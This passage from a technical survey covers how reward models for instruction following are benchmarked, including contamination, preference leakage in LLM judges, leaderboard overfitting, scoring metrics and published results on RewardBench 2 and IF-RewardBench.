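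Researchers can also choose existing tests by release date. Wang and colleagues built reward models on DeepSeek models from January 2025 and excluded benchmarks released more than a month before those DeepSeek models. They kept seven benchmarks, dated December 2024 to October 2025, and rejected six older ones, including the first RewardBench.

This rule is cheap and easy for others to repeat, but it has three weaknesses:

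- A new test can contain old prompts, as IF-RewardBench does.
- The release date of the base model doesn't cover data that developers add later.
- The list of acceptable tests shrinks with every new generation of models. For a base model released in November 2026, the same rule would exclude both IF-RewardBench and RubricBench, which came out that March.

### Exposure inherited from older benchmarks

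Almost two-thirds of IF-RewardBench's instructions come from 14 benchmarks that were already public. Any model trained on one of those benchmarks has also been trained on part of IF-RewardBench, even if its training finished before IF-RewardBench existed. RubricBench and RubricEval also reuse public benchmarks.

The exposure is limited because Wen and colleagues generated new answers and had people grade them. A reward model might have been trained on instructions from Multi-IF, but it could not have learned which of the new answers was better. Since the benchmark became public in March 2026, however, developers have been able to train on the answers and preference labels too, by accident or on purpose.

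Because the instructions come from both benchmarks and real users, a tester can compare a reward model's accuracy on the two groups. If the model does much better on the benchmark instructions, it may have memorised some of them. Those instructions may also be easier, so the tester would need to compare the gap with other models' gaps.

An item in RewardBench may have come from LLMBar, which may have taken it from Alpaca. A dataset's documentation should give each prompt's original source as well as the last place it appeared. Overlap checks should cover those original sources, because a training set could contain an Alpaca prompt that LLMBar later reworded.

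### Preference leakage

A test can lose its independence even when it shares no text with the training data. Li and colleagues call it "preference leakage" when an LLM judge favours a model because that model was trained on data written by the judge or a related model. The trained model, which they call the student, picks up habits of style and format from the model that wrote its data. A judge that shares those habits may overrate the student's answers.

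Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as teachers and as judges:

1. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. The team fine-tuned copies of two small base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers.
3. The resulting students answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).
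4. All three judges compared the answers of each pair of students.

If judging were neutral, a student would win about as often with its own teacher as judge as with another student's teacher. The preference leakage score measures the departure from this. For students 1 and 2:

score = ½ × [(own₁ − mean₁) / mean₁ + (own₂ − mean₂) / mean₂]

Here own₁ is student 1's win rate when its own teacher judges, and mean₁ is its average win rate across the two teachers as judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, each mean is 50%, each fraction is 10/50, and the score is 20%.

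| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The first two rows show a strong bias. A score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% and 38% if the two students are evenly matched. The third row shows almost no bias, but this doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair. The score measures how much two judges differ, so two judges with the same tastes would get a score near zero even if both favored answers that suited those tastes over better ones.

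#### How close the relationship has to be

The team varied the relationship between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher is itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The teacher is itself a student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
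| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage decreased little when it passed through an intermediate model, so a developer who avoids GPT-4o's outputs but uses data from a model trained on them may still have leakage. Leakage also increased with the amount of synthetic data from the related model, and no amount was clearly safe.

The training method mattered even more. The 23.6% score came from training the student to imitate the teacher's answers. The score fell to 5.2% when the student instead trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers written by others. Showing the student four examples in its prompt, without training, produced no bias towards the teacher's own student.

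Judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, with accuracy between 42% and 53% in the better of two test formats. Yet the answers did carry stylistic traces, since a small text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting reduced it almost as much.

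The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues treat Vicuna as a student of GPT-4. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, which uses human votes. A gap that small, in three models from one family, could have other causes.

#### What leakage would do to a reward-model test

Li and colleagues tested judges of policy models, but the same problem can arise when one LLM labels both the training pairs for a reward model and the pairs used to test it. Suppose the LLM wrongly treats coconut as a nut. A reward model that learns from its labels will reject shopping lists with coconut, and the test will mark this as correct.

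An extreme hypothetical case shows how large the effect could be. Two reward models each choose the truly better answer in 80% of pairs, and 10% of the test's labels are wrong.

| Reward model | Agrees with correct labels | Agrees with wrong labels | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the labeller's | 72% of all pairs | 2% of all pairs | 74% |
| Repeats all of the labeller's errors | 80% of all pairs | 10% of all pairs | 90% |

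The two models are equally good, but the second scores 16 points higher. Real models will share only some of their labeller's errors, so the gap should usually be smaller. Reward models also learn from preference labels, which is similar to the condition where Li and colleagues found a score of only 5.2%. The most direct form of this problem inflated o3's score on RubricEval, where o3 was both the labeller and a tested model.

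Reward models are also sometimes trained on data labelled by other reward models. The scores behind all of Skywork's Magpie pairs came from ArmoRM, and Wang and colleagues later used much of Skywork's data to train their own reward models. A test with labels from ArmoRM would therefore favour models from at least two teams, and the connection would be hard to notice from the models' names.

Li and colleagues tried several remedies for GPT-4's bias toward its students, the models trained on its outputs. On human-labelled pairs of answers, they measured this bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other answer.

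| Remedy | Remaining bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A prompt intended to reduce bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a held-out set | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy helped much. It uses separate examples to estimate the bias and then corrects for it. Paraphrasing isn't a dependable fix, because it failed here even though rewriting had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment.

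The best protection for an instruction-following test is to use graders that aren't language models, such as code, which isn't related to any reward model. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on writing, so human graders are most useful for criteria about tone and style. Human graders can also be combined with a language model, as in RewardBench 2's safety section, where GPT-4o judged whether each answer should count as compliant and the team then checked every example by hand.

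A tester who has to rely on LLM graders should use graders from different companies and report accuracy separately for each grader's labels. A reward model that does unusually well on one grader's labels may be related to that grader.

### Training and test sets with the same origins

Datasets often come with a training part and a test part. Keeping them separate prevents copying, but they still share annotators, guidelines and kinds of prompts. A model can learn those conventions and score higher than it would on another team's test.

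Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of the size of this effect. They trained on 164,062 pairs, including 36,255 from HelpSteer3 and 12,000 from the training set of LitBench, a creative-writing dataset. Their seven tests included held-out items from both datasets. The table shows how much their 32-billion-parameter reward model improved over the model they started from.

| Test | Training data from the same source | Gain (points) |
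|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Yes | 12.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Yes | 9.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | No | 17.1 |
| SCAN-HPD | No | 4.0 |
| HREF | No | 2.0 |
| WQ-LMArena | No | 0.5 |
| WPB | No | −2.1 |

The three writing tests give the clearest comparison. The model gained 12.9 points on LitBench, which shares a source with the model's training data, but it gained almost nothing on WQ-LMArena and its score fell slightly on WPB. LitBench bases its labels on how many upvotes each text received, so the model may have learned what earns upvotes more than what makes good writing.

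The largest gain was on RewardBench 2, an important exception because none of the training data came from the same source. The training mix did include mathematics, safety and instruction-following data, and RewardBench 2 also covers those skills. A large gain can therefore have causes other than a shared source, but a score on a test that shares a source with the training data is, on its own, poor evidence of general ability.

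Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, use MRMBench to test what reward models represent internally about qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They take the test items from the validation splits of HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF because developers usually leave those out of training. They also exclude reward models from the leaderboard if they know the models were trained on similar data.

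The second precaution is stronger because it addresses shared conventions as well as copied items. But it depends on developers disclosing their training data, and a strict version would exclude many popular models, such as those trained on Preference 700K, which contains both HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Including these models and marking them would give readers more information than excluding them.

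The documentation for a rubric-based test should state who wrote the rubrics, since sets from one vendor, such as ComplexConstraints and AdvancedIF, may share a way of writing criteria. Writing rubrics without seeing the answers prevents one kind of leakage, but it doesn't prevent leakage through a shared way of writing criteria. The simplest remedy is to add at least one test with different authors, instruction sources and graders.

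### Tuning to a leaderboard

Developers can also overfit to a test without training on any of it. This happens when they train many versions of a reward model, score each on a public benchmark, and release the highest-scoring one. Each such choice uses a little information about the test, and some of the winning version's lead is due to luck.

The chance error in an accuracy score depends on the number of test items, n, and the true accuracy, p:

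standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following section has 160 items. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 160), or 3.9 points. If a developer trains eight equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.4 standard errors, or 5.5 points, too high. Versions of the same model make many of the same errors, so the real inflation will be smaller, but it can still be larger than the gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

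This happened during Skywork's development, when the team compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. The standard Bradley-Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, followed by a variant at 93.7. After the release, the team filtered the training data further, which raised the two models' scores to 96.8 and 95.5. Liu and colleagues held these versions back for more testing and wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected "overfitting or genuinely improved reward signals".

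For another decision, they used an internal validation set instead. On that set, adding difficult safety examples worsened the model's general judgement more than it improved its safety, so they kept only the examples that an earlier version of the model already judged correctly. A private validation set like this lets a team make as many comparisons as it likes without fitting its choices to the public test.

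Benchmark teams can introduce a milder form of the same bias. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for LLM judges, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each answer, and reported the higher score. This is a fair way to show what a judge can do, but it gives LLM judges two attempts where a scalar reward model gets one. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of items would remove the advantage.

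Leaderboards can limit tuning to the test by restricting how often a team may submit, or by keeping part of the test private and publishing scores on both parts. A model that does much better on the public part has probably adapted to it. Developers can also report how many versions they scored before choosing one, and run the chosen version once on a test they haven't used before.

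## Scoring reward models and reading the results

With the labels in place, a tester runs the reward model on every answer and reduces its scores to a few figures. Suppose a reward model gives the five shopping lists from the dominance example these scores:

| Answer | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 2.1 |
| C | Seven items | 2.4 |
| E | Ham | 0.7 |
| F | Ham, seven items | 0.9 |
| G | Too long, walnuts | 0.2 |

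The criteria determine six preferences: A over each of the other four, C over F, and E over F. The reward model gets four of them right. It wrongly puts C above A, and F above E. A tester could report this in three ways:

- Pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.
- A simple rank correlation subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and divides by the total, which gives (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.
- Best-of-five selection fails, because the highest score goes to C, the list with seven items.

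If a model never gives two answers the same score, the simple correlation is twice the accuracy minus one, so the first two figures carry the same information. The third can differ between models that match on the first two. For example, another reward model might score A 2.4, F 2.1, C 0.9, E 0.7 and G 0.2. It also gets four of the six preferences right, but it picks A.

For best-of-N, only the top of the ranking matters. In training, mistakes lower down can also matter, because some reinforcement learning methods score a group of answers to one prompt and reward each answer relative to the others. Putting two of the worst answers in the wrong order then gives the policy model a wrong signal. For this reason, Wen and colleagues chose a ranking metric for IF-RewardBench.

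Testers sometimes want to know whether an evaluator can rank policy models. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* compares accuracy with Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between rankings, and finds that they seem to capture different abilities. It suggests that accuracy may suit training, where the evaluator ranks individual answers, and that Spearman correlation may suit ranking models.

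### Undecided pairs and Kendall's tau

The five shopping lists also form four undecided pairs, such as C and E. Wen and colleagues report a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b, which allows for ties:

tau-b = (right − wrong) / √(pairs the model orders × pairs the labels order)

Neither their paper nor its appendix explains how undecided pairs enter this formula. If the calculation leaves them out, the result is 2 / √(6 × 6), or 0.33, as before. If it treats them as ties in the labels, the model orders ten pairs and the labels order only six, so the result is 2 / √(10 × 6), or 0.26. Under this second rule, a model that got all six preferences right would score only 0.77.

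The choice of rule affects how to read the published scores. An instruction in IF-RewardBench has on average about 7 answers, which form about 22 pairs, 11 of them labeled. Under the second rule, an evaluator that never gives ties could reach a tau of only about 0.70. A tau of 0.133 would mean a pairwise accuracy of roughly 57% under the first rule and 59% under the second, and a tau of 0.513 would mean roughly 76% and 86%.

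Comparisons between evaluators that do the same task hold under either rule. Anyone adding a new model to the published results should use the benchmark's released code, because a general statistics library might handle undecided pairs differently.

### What guessing would score

Random scores would rank 50% of pairs correctly, give a tau of 0 and pick the right answer out of four 25% of the time. A score of 45% is therefore worse than guessing on LLMBar but much better than guessing on RewardBench 2.

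Best-of-four accuracy and pairwise accuracy are hard to compare directly. If a reward model's errors behave like normally distributed noise, picking the best of four answers 40% of the time corresponds to picking the better of two about 64% of the time, and a best-of-four accuracy of 66% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 83%.

Running the same items differently can also change the chance level. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each of RewardBench 2's mathematics and safety items into three pairwise comparisons and counts the item as correct only if all three are right. A judge that guessed at random on each comparison would pass 12.5% of the items. A model that gave each answer one random score would still pass 25%, because a single score per answer keeps the comparisons consistent.

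Scoring also needs a rule for tied ratings. Malik and colleagues found that LLM judges often gave several answers the same rating when they rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. A judge gets half a point if it ties the correct answer with one other for first place, a third if it ties it with two others, and a quarter if it ties it with all three. A judge that rated everything 7 would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing.

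### When several answers are equally good

A reward model should also give similar scores to answers that are equally good. Two shopping lists that meet all five criteria shouldn't get very different scores because one lists lentils first. Accuracy on preference pairs can't reveal this problem, because none of the pairs contain two equally good answers.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests reward models with 102 questions that have many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

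| | Red | Green | Blue | Brown | Gap among correct answers | Margin over brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Model 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Both invented models pass the first check, but only model 1 passes the second. If model 2 were used in training, it would push the policy model towards answering "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

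The Ties questions are much simpler than a multi-part instruction, so a good score on them doesn't show that a model gives similar scores to equally compliant shopping lists. A tester can check this directly with pairs of responses that have equal grades, which IF-RewardBench leaves out of its preferences.

### The margin of error on 160 items

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score. For a score of 40% on Precise IF, the margin is 7.6 points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 48%. A test would need roughly 1,000 items to reduce the margin to three points.

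Comparing two models on the same items requires a different calculation, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose one model scores 45% and another 40%. The first is right and the second wrong on 20 items, and the reverse is true on 12. The difference is 8 items, with a standard error of about √(20 + 12), or 5.7, so the first model's lead is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

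The margin of error is about 12 points on the roughly 60 Precise IF prompts that Yue and colleagues used for testing. They averaged three runs, which reduces the error from randomness in the judge's answers but not the error from having so few prompts. Their scores also aren't comparable with the published ones, because they tested on only part of the section.

The 9,145 preferences in IF-RewardBench are not independent, because a reward model that misreads one instruction may get all 11 of that instruction's preferences wrong. A tester should therefore estimate the error in the score by repeatedly drawing instructions at random with replacement, keeping each instruction's preferences together, and recalculating the score each time.

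### RewardBench 2 results

The 17 dedicated reward models that Malik and colleagues listed in June 2025 all scored between 35.0% and 45.0% on Precise IF. Their ranking means little because each score has a margin of error of nearly eight points. The best LLM judge scored 55.3%. Scores have risen a good deal since then.

| Model | Type | Precise IF | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 55.3% | RewardBench 2, June 2025 |
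| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 61.9% | RewardBench 2, later version |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Dedicated | 66.3% | RewardBench 2, later version |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LLM judge | 68.1% | IF-RewardBench, March 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | LLM judge | 71.3% | IF-RewardBench, March 2026 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | LLM judge | 79.4% | IF-RewardBench, March 2026 |

The Skywork result shows that a small dedicated model can do well on this test. Skywork's two earlier 8B models, also built on Llama 3.1, scored 42.5% and 40.6%. Since the size and model family stayed the same, most of the gain probably came from the new training data.

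Model size made no clear difference in Malik and colleagues' own experiments. Their reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 44.4%, and the one built on the 70B version scored 41.9%. Starting from an instruction-tuned model may have helped. Reward models built on the Llama and Qwen base models each scored 36.2%, while those built on the instruction-tuned versions each scored 44.4%, a difference of 13 items.

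Different teams can get different scores for the same model. Wen and colleagues measured 64.4% for the Skywork model, three fewer correct items than in the RewardBench 2 table, and 38.8% for the 70B reward model, five fewer. Scalar models don't sample their scores, so the differences may come from a detail such as how each team formatted the conversation.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is a weak measure of instruction following because it is an unweighted average of six sections. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranked second overall in June 2025 with 76.7, partly because it scored above 95 on safety and focus. Its score on Precise IF, the instruction-following section, was 37.2, lower than that of most models ranked below it.

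### IF-RewardBench results

Wen and colleagues tested evaluators with and without a rubric. Without one, a scalar reward model scored each answer, and an LLM judge compared every pair of answers to an instruction. The team converted the judge's verdicts to an Elo rating for each answer. With a rubric, an LLM judge graded each answer on every criterion, and the answer's score was the share of criteria it met. The scalar reward models could be tested only without a rubric.

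| Evaluator | Tau without a rubric | Tau with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Not tested | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | Not possible |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | Not possible |
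| RRM-32B | 0.072 | Not possible |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 0.020 | Not possible |

The best result with a rubric (0.609) and the best without one (0.513) come from different models, so the gap between them overstates the benefit of a rubric. Gemini-3-Flash gained only 0.059 with a rubric, while GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-32B gained more than twice as much.

A rubric also helped the weaker judges more than extra computation did. Without a rubric, comparing answers five times and taking a majority vote raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.270 to 0.302 and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.129 to 0.165.

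The human score of 0.755 comes from people who graded with the rubric and had not helped set the labels. Nobody measured how well people rank these answers without a rubric, so there is no human benchmark for the dedicated models' task.

### Single-turn and multi-turn instructions

The averages in the last table weight single-turn, multi-turn and system-prompt instructions equally and hide some large differences between them. Wen and colleagues conclude that, without a rubric, multi-turn instructions are significantly harder to judge than single-turn ones. That is true of the leading judges but not of every model.

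| Evaluator | Single-turn, no rubric | Multi-turn, no rubric | Single-turn, rubric | Multi-turn, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 0.789 | 0.714 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 0.639 | 0.570 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.561 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.359 | 0.412 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.429 | 0.428 |
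| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.109 | 0.208 | Not possible | Not possible |
| RRM-32B | 0.144 | 0.069 | Not possible | Not possible |

Without a rubric, Gemini-3-Flash drops from 0.589 on single-turn instructions to 0.460 on multi-turn ones. With a rubric, it scores slightly higher on multi-turn instructions, probably because the rubric already lists the constraints that still apply. In the shopping-list conversation, a judge with a rubric only has to answer c2 instead of remembering that the user is vegetarian.

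On single-turn instructions, the rubric did not help the best judges. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower with it, and GPT-5-mini's score hardly changed. These models can apparently find the constraints in a single message without one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rubric, though, because with it the judge graded all the criteria for an answer in one call, while without it the judge compared every pair of answers separately.

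Even with the rubric, Gemini-3-Pro and the human graders both did worse on multi-turn instructions than on single-turn ones, although the multi-turn instructions have fewer constraints on average (4.5 versus 5.5).

Three of the five scalar reward models, including the two best, scored higher on multi-turn instructions, while all three reasoning judges scored lower. Some of these differences may be noise. If tau has a standard deviation of 0.5 across instructions, which is a guess, the difference between the two settings has a margin of error of about 0.085. Gemini-3-Flash's drop of 0.129 would be well outside that margin, the 70B model's gain of 0.099 just outside it, and Skywork's gain of 0.052 well within it.

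If the gains are real, they could be explained by the multi-turn set, which has fewer constraints and draws heavily on Multi-IF's simple format rules. The weakest general models in this comparison, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, also did slightly better on multi-turn instructions. Moving some detailed constraints to an earlier turn has little effect on an evaluator that already overlooks most of them, but it can hurt a careful judge more.

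None of this makes the scalar models good at judging conversations. Gemini-3-Flash's lower multi-turn score is still more than twice as high as theirs.

### System prompts

System prompts look like the hardest setting for most evaluators without a rubric, in large part because of the 50 IHEval instructions, which contain conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Wen and colleagues report separate scores for these 50, so readers can estimate the average for the other 197.

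| Evaluator, no rubric | Single-turn | All system-prompt | The 50 from IHEval | The other 197 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.208 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.189 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.039 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.406 | 0.17 |

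The estimate assumes that every instruction counts equally in the published average. Without the IHEval instructions, most of these models do about as well with system prompts as with single-turn instructions. GPT-5-mini is the main exception.

The negative scores mean that the models usually chose the answer that broke the system prompt. GLM-4.6's score of −0.568 means it chose wrongly in at least three-quarters of the pairs. Random errors would give a score near zero, so this result suggests that the model detected the conflict but applied the wrong priority. A developer whose users rarely contradict the system prompt could reasonably give these 50 instructions less weight.

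With a rubric, GLM-4.6 scores 0.409 on the full set of system-prompt instructions. Part of the improvement over its score without a rubric comes from the rubric listing only the system prompt's requirements, which resolves the conflict between instructions for the judge. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the judge has learned which instruction takes priority.

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) adds two newer evaluators to the comparison without a rubric: the general model Qwen3.5-27B and Skill-RM itself, which judges answers using written evaluation procedures. Gemini-3-Flash still did better on system prompts, which the paper describes as the main remaining gap.

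### More constraints, longer conversations and better answers

Wen and colleagues found that evaluators did worse as instructions gained constraints, when conversations reached four or more turns, and when stronger models wrote the answers. Scores also dipped for instructions with two turns and fewer than three constraints, an exception they traced to the IHEval conflicts.

Extra constraints can make a judge more likely to misrank two answers, even when it has a rubric. Suppose the answers differ on one criterion, and the judge gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time. With three criteria, the judge gives four verdicts on the two criteria where the answers are alike, and has a 19% chance of getting at least one of them wrong. With ten criteria, it gives 18 such verdicts, and the chance rises to 60%. Some mistakes will cancel out, but others will create a tie or reverse the ranking.

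Without a rubric, the judge also has to find the constraints. A nut in a list that should be nut-free is easy to notice when the prompt has two requirements, but easier to miss when the judge also has to check length, layout, tone and role.

Stronger models' answers are harder to rank, probably because they are better and more alike. A strong model may write eight answers that differ only in whether the list has six items or seven, while a weak model may ignore half the request in one answer and follow all of it in the next. However, the strong and weak models answered different instructions, which weakens the evidence for this effect.

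A developer training a frontier policy model should test the reward model on that policy model's own answers. An average score that includes answers from several 8B models will probably overstate how well the reward model does on them.

### Why dedicated models score so low

Wen and colleagues take the low scores of dedicated reward models as a sign that they generalise poorly. But model size is a confounder, because most of the top-scoring judges are much larger than the dedicated models.

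The scalar reward models do fairly well against general models of similar size. Skywork's 8B model scored 0.133, compared with 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.097 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.129 for the much larger Qwen-3-32B. The 70B reward model scored 0.124, compared with 0.054 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training a model to score answers therefore seems to have helped. The comparison doesn't include a dedicated reward model as large as the leading judges, so we can't tell from these results how well one would do.

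The training data could be another cause, because labels for overall preference often reflect qualities other than compliance. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to rely on cues like better prose or more useful detail. When one model writes every answer to an instruction, as in IF-RewardBench, those cues no longer indicate which answer complies better.

An LLM judge also has the advantage of a grading prompt, which the team used to prioritize instruction following in comparisons. A scalar reward model has no such prompt, so it scores responses on whatever mixture of qualities it learned in training.

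A lack of written reasoning is a less convincing explanation, because the three reasoning judges, RRM-32B, RM-R1 and M-Prometheus, scored between 0.020 and 0.072, lower than the two best scalar models. The general reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.178. Writing out an explanation doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned to check each constraint.

The Skywork model's results support the idea that these models struggle with combinations of constraints. It beat the 70B reward model by 24 points on Precise IF, but the two scored almost the same on IF-RewardBench. A model can get good at spotting a missing emoji or a forbidden letter without learning to keep track of five requirements from a system prompt and two earlier messages.

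### Which tests still separate the models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. LLMBar's adversarial pairs are nearly saturated. In March 2026, Wen and colleagues ran 15 evaluators on these 319 pairs, and 9 of them scored between 82% and 89%, with a margin of error of about four points. The Skywork model scored 88.1%, whereas the early reward models tested in 2023 scored below 40%.

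Without a rubric, those nine evaluators score between 0.054 and 0.513 on IF-RewardBench. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored lowest, though it reached 83.1% on LLMBar. Many models can now detect when a polished answer departs from the request, but it is harder to detect when an otherwise good answer breaks one of six constraints.

Wen and colleagues also say RewardBench 2's instruction-following items are nearing saturation, based on the pairwise accuracy of five judges. The benchmark's own scoring, which requires the right answer to beat all three others, leaves more room for improvement. The same nine evaluators scored between 38.1% and 79.4%, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash, missed 33 of the 160 items.

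Scores on IF-RewardBench had the most room to improve in March 2026, but the benchmark's labels limit what a high score can show. If a judge with a rubric scores above the human score of 0.755, that could mean it checks constraints better than a typical annotator, or only that it has learned the habits of the people who set the labels.

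## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its success in best-of-N selection fairly well, but is a much poorer guide to whether it will produce better answers when used for reinforcement learning. In selection, the reward model only has to pick a good answer from those the policy model already writes. In reinforcement learning, training on the reward model's scores changes the policy model, which then writes answers unlike any in the benchmark.

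### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models select from a set of answers. An early version of the open model Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, which cover skills including mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following (IFEval). Each reward model scored the same answers, and the one it scored highest counted as the system's reply.

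The reward models' average scores on these tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on RewardBench 2. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The correlation was weaker for IFEval, and IFEval scores also correlated less with scores on the other tests, so 0.87 is a poor guide to how well RewardBench 2 predicts instruction following.

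The 113 models also cover a very wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues published individual scores for 17 of them. The correlation across all 17 is about 0.92, but it drops to about 0.66 without the three worst, which the team deliberately trained on reversed labels. A developer choosing between two good reward models should expect the benchmark to help less than the correlation of 0.87 suggests.

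The team also tried stronger policy models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that it made little difference which answer a reward model picked. The correlation therefore applies to a fairly weak policy model that often gets things wrong.

### Choosing the best of eight on new instructions

Wen and colleagues tested only instruction following. They sampled 300 new instructions from a chat platform and removed any that resembled existing benchmark items. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers, and people graded every answer on every constraint. Fifteen evaluators, including three scalar reward models, then each picked the answer they judged best without seeing a rubric. An evaluator's result is the average share of constraints that its chosen answers met.

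The team used Somers' D to measure how well each benchmark predicted these results. For every pair of evaluators, the benchmark either puts them in the same order as the selection test or reverses them:

Somers' D = (same order − reversed) / pairs that the selection test orders

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a benchmark unrelated to the selection results would give a value of about 0. Fifteen evaluators form 105 pairs. The table gives the values calculated from the evaluators' published scores.

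| Benchmark | Same order | Reversed | Tied | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 96 | 9 | 0 | 0.83 |
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 85 | 19 | 1 | 0.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 84 | 20 | 1 | 0.61 |
| IFBench (Peng and colleagues) | 83 | 22 | 0 | 0.58 |

All four benchmarks are useful, and IF-RewardBench best predicts results on the selection test. Part of its lead may come from its similarity to that test. The same team made both, with the same annotation procedure, the same pool of 16 answer-writing models and the same way of turning an LLM judge's comparisons into a ranking. A selection test from another team would make the comparison fairer.

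The differences in the selection results are also small. The best evaluator's choices met 85.7% of the constraints, while those of the worst, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, met 79.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a tau of 0.000 on IF-RewardBench, so random choices would probably score close to 79.6% too. Ten of the 15 evaluators fall between 79.6% and 82.1%, and much of their order may be due to chance.

All twelve general language models among the evaluators rank answers better on IF-RewardBench with a rubric, but eight of them chose slightly worse answers when they used one. For example, GLM-4.6's ranking improves a great deal with the rubric, but the share of constraints its chosen answers met fell from 83.7% to 81.7%.

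Ties are a likely reason. Rubric scores take only a few values, so several of the eight answers will often share the top score, and Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of tied answers. Without a rubric, the judge compares all 28 pairs of answers, which separates them more finely. A developer could grade with the rubric first and then compare only the answers that tie for first place.

### Training with 17 reward models

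Malik and colleagues trained 17 copies of the same Tulu model, each with a different reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. They then averaged each trained model's scores on nine general tests. The original model averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
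| Built on Tulu, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
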